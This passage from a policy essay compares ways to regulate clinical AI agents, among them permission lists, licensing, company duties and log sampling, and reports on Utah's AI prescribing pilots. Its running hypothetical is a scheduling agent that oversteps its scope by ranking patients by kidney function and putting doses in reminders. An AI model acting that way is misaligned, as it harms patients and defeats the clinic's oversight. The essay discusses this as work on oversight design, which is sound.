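- **Messages:** send the clinic's standard reminders, with only the date and time filled in.
- **Code:** run programs on appointments and test dates only.

The agent could still find patients who had missed a test. It couldn't rank them by kidney function, because it wouldn't have everyone's results, and it couldn't put a dose in the reminders, because they would have no space for one. But it could still add a new dose to a visit summary if the doctor's notes mentioned the kidney result.

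The company that sells the agent would have to build the list into the product. Adding a tool or a type of data would trigger a new review, and such additions are much easier to notice than a change of purpose. Testing is also manageable, because testers can make forbidden requests and check that the software blocks them.

Utah uses a permission list in a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The AI may renew only about 190 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, so they have a chance to catch a drug that isn't on the list.

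Deciding how much data an agent should have is harder. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the health record kept by the patient's usual doctor. A full record could reveal a reason not to renew a prescription, but it would also give an agent data it could use for tasks nobody had approved.

A permission list fails if someone sets it up wrongly, as when Anthropic's testers believed they had cut off a model's internet access when they had not. It can also fail even when every item on it is harmless. The clinic agent could use data it was allowed to use, such as patients' ages and the number of tests they had missed, to crudely rank them by urgency.

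### What the model can do

A capability-based rule applies to a model because of what it can do, regardless of what its developer sells it for. Testers measure the model's abilities before release, and the developer takes on duties if the results cross a threshold. The EU AI Act similarly uses training compute as a sign of systemic risk.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 proposed voluntary government review of some of the most powerful models before release. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says the review would apply to "covered frontier models" that affect national security. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the government would get access up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement,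 but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The advantage of such a rule is that a developer can't avoid it by marketing a product for a narrow purpose. Alon Bergman, a researcher at Penn LDI, objects that the government reviews the model, while the risk to patients comes from how someone deploys it. The clinic agent and a recipe app could use the same model, and both would get the same result from the review.

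A regulator could add medical tests, for example of whether a model can rank patients or calculate doses. Nearly every current general-purpose model could do these things to some extent, so a low threshold would also cover the recipe app. A high threshold would miss a clinic agent built on an older, weaker model, which is more likely to rank patients badly. Capability tests suit dangers that grow with a model's ability, such as help with making weapons, but a bad waiting list is more likely to come from a weak model with too much access.

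### A licence to practise

A state licenses a doctor after examinations and supervised training, and a medical board can later restrict or revoke the licence. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether clinical AI should have a licence too. They think the FDA's framework for software as a medical device was built around narrow, well-defined tasks and doesn't suit language models well.

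In the system Penn LDI describes, an AI would first pass technical tests of specified competencies, then work under supervision in accredited health systems, much as a new doctor does a residency. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. A new federal board would ideally run the system, but the FDA could handle the testing before licensing, and state medical boards could handle discipline. For riskier functions, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm. Liability would shift to the developer as the AI became more autonomous.

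*FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, from CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, reports that the developer would get the base model licensed. But a clinic uses a finished product with its own tools and instructions, so much of the checking would have to be done locally.

Bergman and two physicians, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, made a more specific proposal in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. The AI would have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients under supervision. The licence would cover one setting and last a year or two. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would set the standard, and its decisions would bind the states.

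Congress has also considered a bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off if the state authorised the AI and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. The AI would therefore still need an intended use that the FDA could assess. Bressman and colleagues thought independent practice by AI "may still be a stretch".

Supporters of licensing could put more emphasis on its advantage over device law, which is that it applies to what someone does, whatever their job title. A receptionist who changes patients' doses is practising medicine without a licence. If the same rule applied to AI, the clinic agent's message about metformin could be a violation even though its maker sold the agent for scheduling. A legislature would still have to decide whether to hold the seller or the clinic responsible.

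A medical board that suspends a doctor removes one person from work, but a board that suspended a model could stop an agent at 300 clinics on the same morning. It might therefore hesitate even when the evidence for suspension was strong. If the developer replaced the model with a new version, the board would also have to decide whether the old examination results still counted.

### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

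Utah has tested part of this idea on real patients, although it gave Doctronic a temporary waiver of state rules, not a licence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can grant a waiver only with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The Doctronic pilot started in January 2026. A patient who wants a renewal goes through these steps:

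1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. Under the agreement, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, physicians check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Doctronic must log every decision and send the state monthly reports, and either side can end the agreement at any time. Patients keep their right to sue. The waiver lasts 12 months, and Doctronic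 can ask for one extension of up to 12 more months.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 per cent of the time and wanted more information the rest of the time. In 97 per cent of cases, either that physician or a second one approved. Physicians agreed with 69 per cent of the AI's decisions to escalate and thought the rest were too cautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The state has started an independent review.

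The 97 per cent figure is generous, because a renewal counted as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a fairer comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

The results provide little evidence about rare errors. Suppose physicians checked one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and found no dangerous ones. The true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, because at that rate physicians would have about a one in twenty chance of finding none.

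About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of its reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

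Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked in April for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They argued that a renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient's dose, side effects or other medicines may have changed. They had also learned of the agreement only after the pilot began. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the request in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it didn't address the board's concern about later phases, in which patients could get their medicine before any physician had reviewed the case.

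TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI injured someone. The state has since updated the terms to clarify liability, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after a customer has accepted it, and those changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

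Utah's own programme has grown quickly. It has allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's AI must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. In autumn 2026 Utah also let Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions, for acne treatments that patients put on their skin.

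Nolla says its system can choose only from preapproved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured clinical data. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a staged start like Doctronic's, in which physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then conduct daily reviews of prescriptions for the next 500. This growth differs from an agent broadening its own tasks, because officials approved each new task and set limits on it beforehand. Mello's warning still applies if each approval makes the next one seem routine.

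The waivers also leave federal law in place. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a medical device and whether it needed FDA review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. That position lets Utah gather evidence, but a company that relies on it has no guarantee that a future commissioner will keep it.

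### Duties on the company

Entity-based regulation places duties on a company because of its size, its activities or its record, and those duties cover everything it makes. Bank supervisors take this approach when they examine how a bank manages risk across its whole business. An AI company might have to keep a safety team, report incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and let outsiders audit its controls.

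The FDA tried a version of this for software makers from 2017 to 2022. Its precertification pilot assessed companies' quality practices in the hope of asking for less evidence about each product. The agency concluded that a full programme would need new powers from Congress. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines this approach with capability-based regulation, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

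This approach is appealing for agents because a company's duties don't end when its product changes. The clinic agent's seller would have to look for dangerous scripts and report them even if nobody could say whether the agent was still the same product. Utah's agreement includes a small example of such a duty, requiring Doctronic to have the expertise and money to run its service responsibly and a plan to monitor known and unknown risks.

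The evidence would come from audits, incident records and interviews with staff. It would be indirect, because a company with excellent procedures can still sell an agent that ranks patients badly. A threshold based on revenue would probably also put the main duties on the wrong company. The model's developer may be huge, but the company that connected the model to patients' records and sells the clinic agent could have 40 employees. A threshold low enough to include that seller would also cover thousands of other small firms. The regulator could limit the duties to companies that make medical products, but it would then need to know what the products were for.

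### Sampling the logs

A regulator could also allow an agent to be used on the condition that the seller or the clinic checks what it does. Their reviewers would read the logs for a random sample of its tasks each month, and a task outside the agreed scope would trigger a new review of the product.

How well this works depends on how many tasks they read. Suppose the clinic agent does ten tasks outside its scope in a month, and reviewers read a random 5 per cent of all its tasks. The chance that they miss any one of the ten is 0.95, so the chance that they miss all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. They therefore have a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one:

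1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If they read 20 per cent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.80^10, or about 89 per cent.

| Tasks outside scope | 5% reviewed | 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% | More than 99% |

A reviewer who checked 5 per cent of the agent's tasks would take two months on average to see one outside its scope, and by then the agent would have done 20 such tasks. If the agent did 2,000 tasks a month and each took three minutes to check, raising the share to 20 per cent would increase the checking time from five hours a month to 20.

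The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every out-of-scope task they read. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one at a 5 per cent review rate would fall from 40 to 22 per cent. They could easily miss the kidney ranking, for example, if the logs left out the agent's scripts.

Sampling works much better for the seller than for a single clinic. If the agent did ten such tasks at each of 300 clinics, a 5 per cent sample of the combined logs would contain about 150 of them. The seller would almost certainly notice a common problem within the first month, but could easily miss a problem that affected only one clinic with an unusual records system.

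Utah's third phase calls for a monthly review of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, so a few mistakes could go unnoticed for some time. Fierce Healthcare reports that 10 per cent sampling would begin in the second phase, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every renewal at that stage, which gives them a chance to catch even a single bad one.

Doctronic also proposed having a language model check every patient interaction. Automatic checks like this can flag specific events, such as a new saved script or a request for unusual data, for a person to review. Random sampling is still useful because it can reveal kinds of mistakes the automatic checks miss.

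### An agent that runs a ward

Monitoring and permissions become harder when an agent coordinates other systems. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) sort AI by how many tasks it does and how many patients it affects. A program that predicts low blood pressure in one patient fits existing device law well, as does one whose only purpose is to rank a whole ward by risk of deterioration. Broader systems are harder to approve, but the researchers think device law could cover them with some changes.

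Their hardest case is an "orchestrating" system that supervises a whole unit. It might collect readings from bedside monitors, choose a suitable diagnostic program, alert the staff, arrange a scan and write up what happened. No such system is on the market, and the researchers found no studies of AI agents in intensive care. They conclude that current rules can't assign such a system a risk class. The MDR's provision for combinations of devices assumes that the combination stays fixed.

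Freyer and colleagues propose approving the medical parts separately and then regulating how they work together. Changing one part would require checking its effect on the whole system. Hospitals would introduce the system in stages, starting with tests on stored data and simulations, and increase its autonomy gradually under supervision. The system would need clear limits on its authority, and staff would need to be able to reverse its actions easily.

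Another suggestion is "agentic oversight", in which an independent language model supervises the model in charge. If the supervising model missed a mistake, the hospital would need records showing what happened and who was responsible.

Freyer and colleagues discuss lighter measures for simpler products. One, proposed earlier by a group also led by Freyer, is to extend enforcement discretion to low-risk AI. They warn that regulators would then have to watch the market closely to make sure the products were low-risk. Another is to let developers choose a review route suited to their system.

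The clinic agent is a small version of the orchestrating system because it mixes clerical scripts with medical ones. Approving parts separately would not help with the kidney script, which didn't exist when the clinic bought the agent. But the seller could stop the agent from writing medical tools and let it call an approved kidney calculator that someone has tested. The agent's decision to use the result to rank patients would still need its own limit.

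### The clinic agent under all five approaches

The table assumes that each approach is in force and that the seller has described the agent as scheduling and summarising software.

| Approach | What triggers a duty | Who bears it | Effect on the clinic agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Adding a tool, action or type of data | Seller, and the clinic if it adds a connection | Blocks the kidney ranking and the dose message; allows the list of missed tests | The agent ranks patients using permitted data |
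| Capability | The model crosses a test threshold | Model developer | Probably none, unless the tests cover medicine | The tests look for different dangers |
| Licence | Doing clinical work | Developer, with supervising clinicians and institutions | The dose message needs a licence; the ranking probably does too | The seller never applies, and nobody notices the clinical work |
| Company | Size, activity or record | Model developer or seller | The seller must look for and report dangerous scripts, if the rules cover it | The seller is too small for the rules to apply |
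| Monitoring | A reviewer finds a task outside scope | Seller or clinic | The ranking and the message trigger a new review once someone sees them | Patients are affected before anyone finds the task |

Permissions would prevent the most harm in this case, because they would stop two of the agent's steps before they affected a patient. Monitoring complements permissions well, since it can reveal a crude ranking that they allow. A licence would be expensive for a scheduling product, but sensible if the seller wanted the agent to adjust doses.

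Monitoring depends on a statement of purpose more than the other methods do, because a reviewer can't call a task out of scope unless someone has written down the scope. A licence needs one too, in the form of a scope of practice. Software can enforce a permission list without any record of what the agent is for, but the person who writes the list has to know. Otherwise they would have no reason to let a scheduling agent read test dates but not test results.

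Capability tests and duties on companies can apply without a stated purpose. They are therefore useful for dangers that a model poses in any product, but they can't distinguish an agent that books appointments from one that decides who can wait. To tell these apart, a regulator would have to ask what the agent is for or watch what it does.

Several of these approaches would also take the final say over an agent's purpose away from its seller. Doctronic drafted the description of its renewal service in Utah, but the state had to agree to it, and any change needs written approval from the director of the state's AI office.
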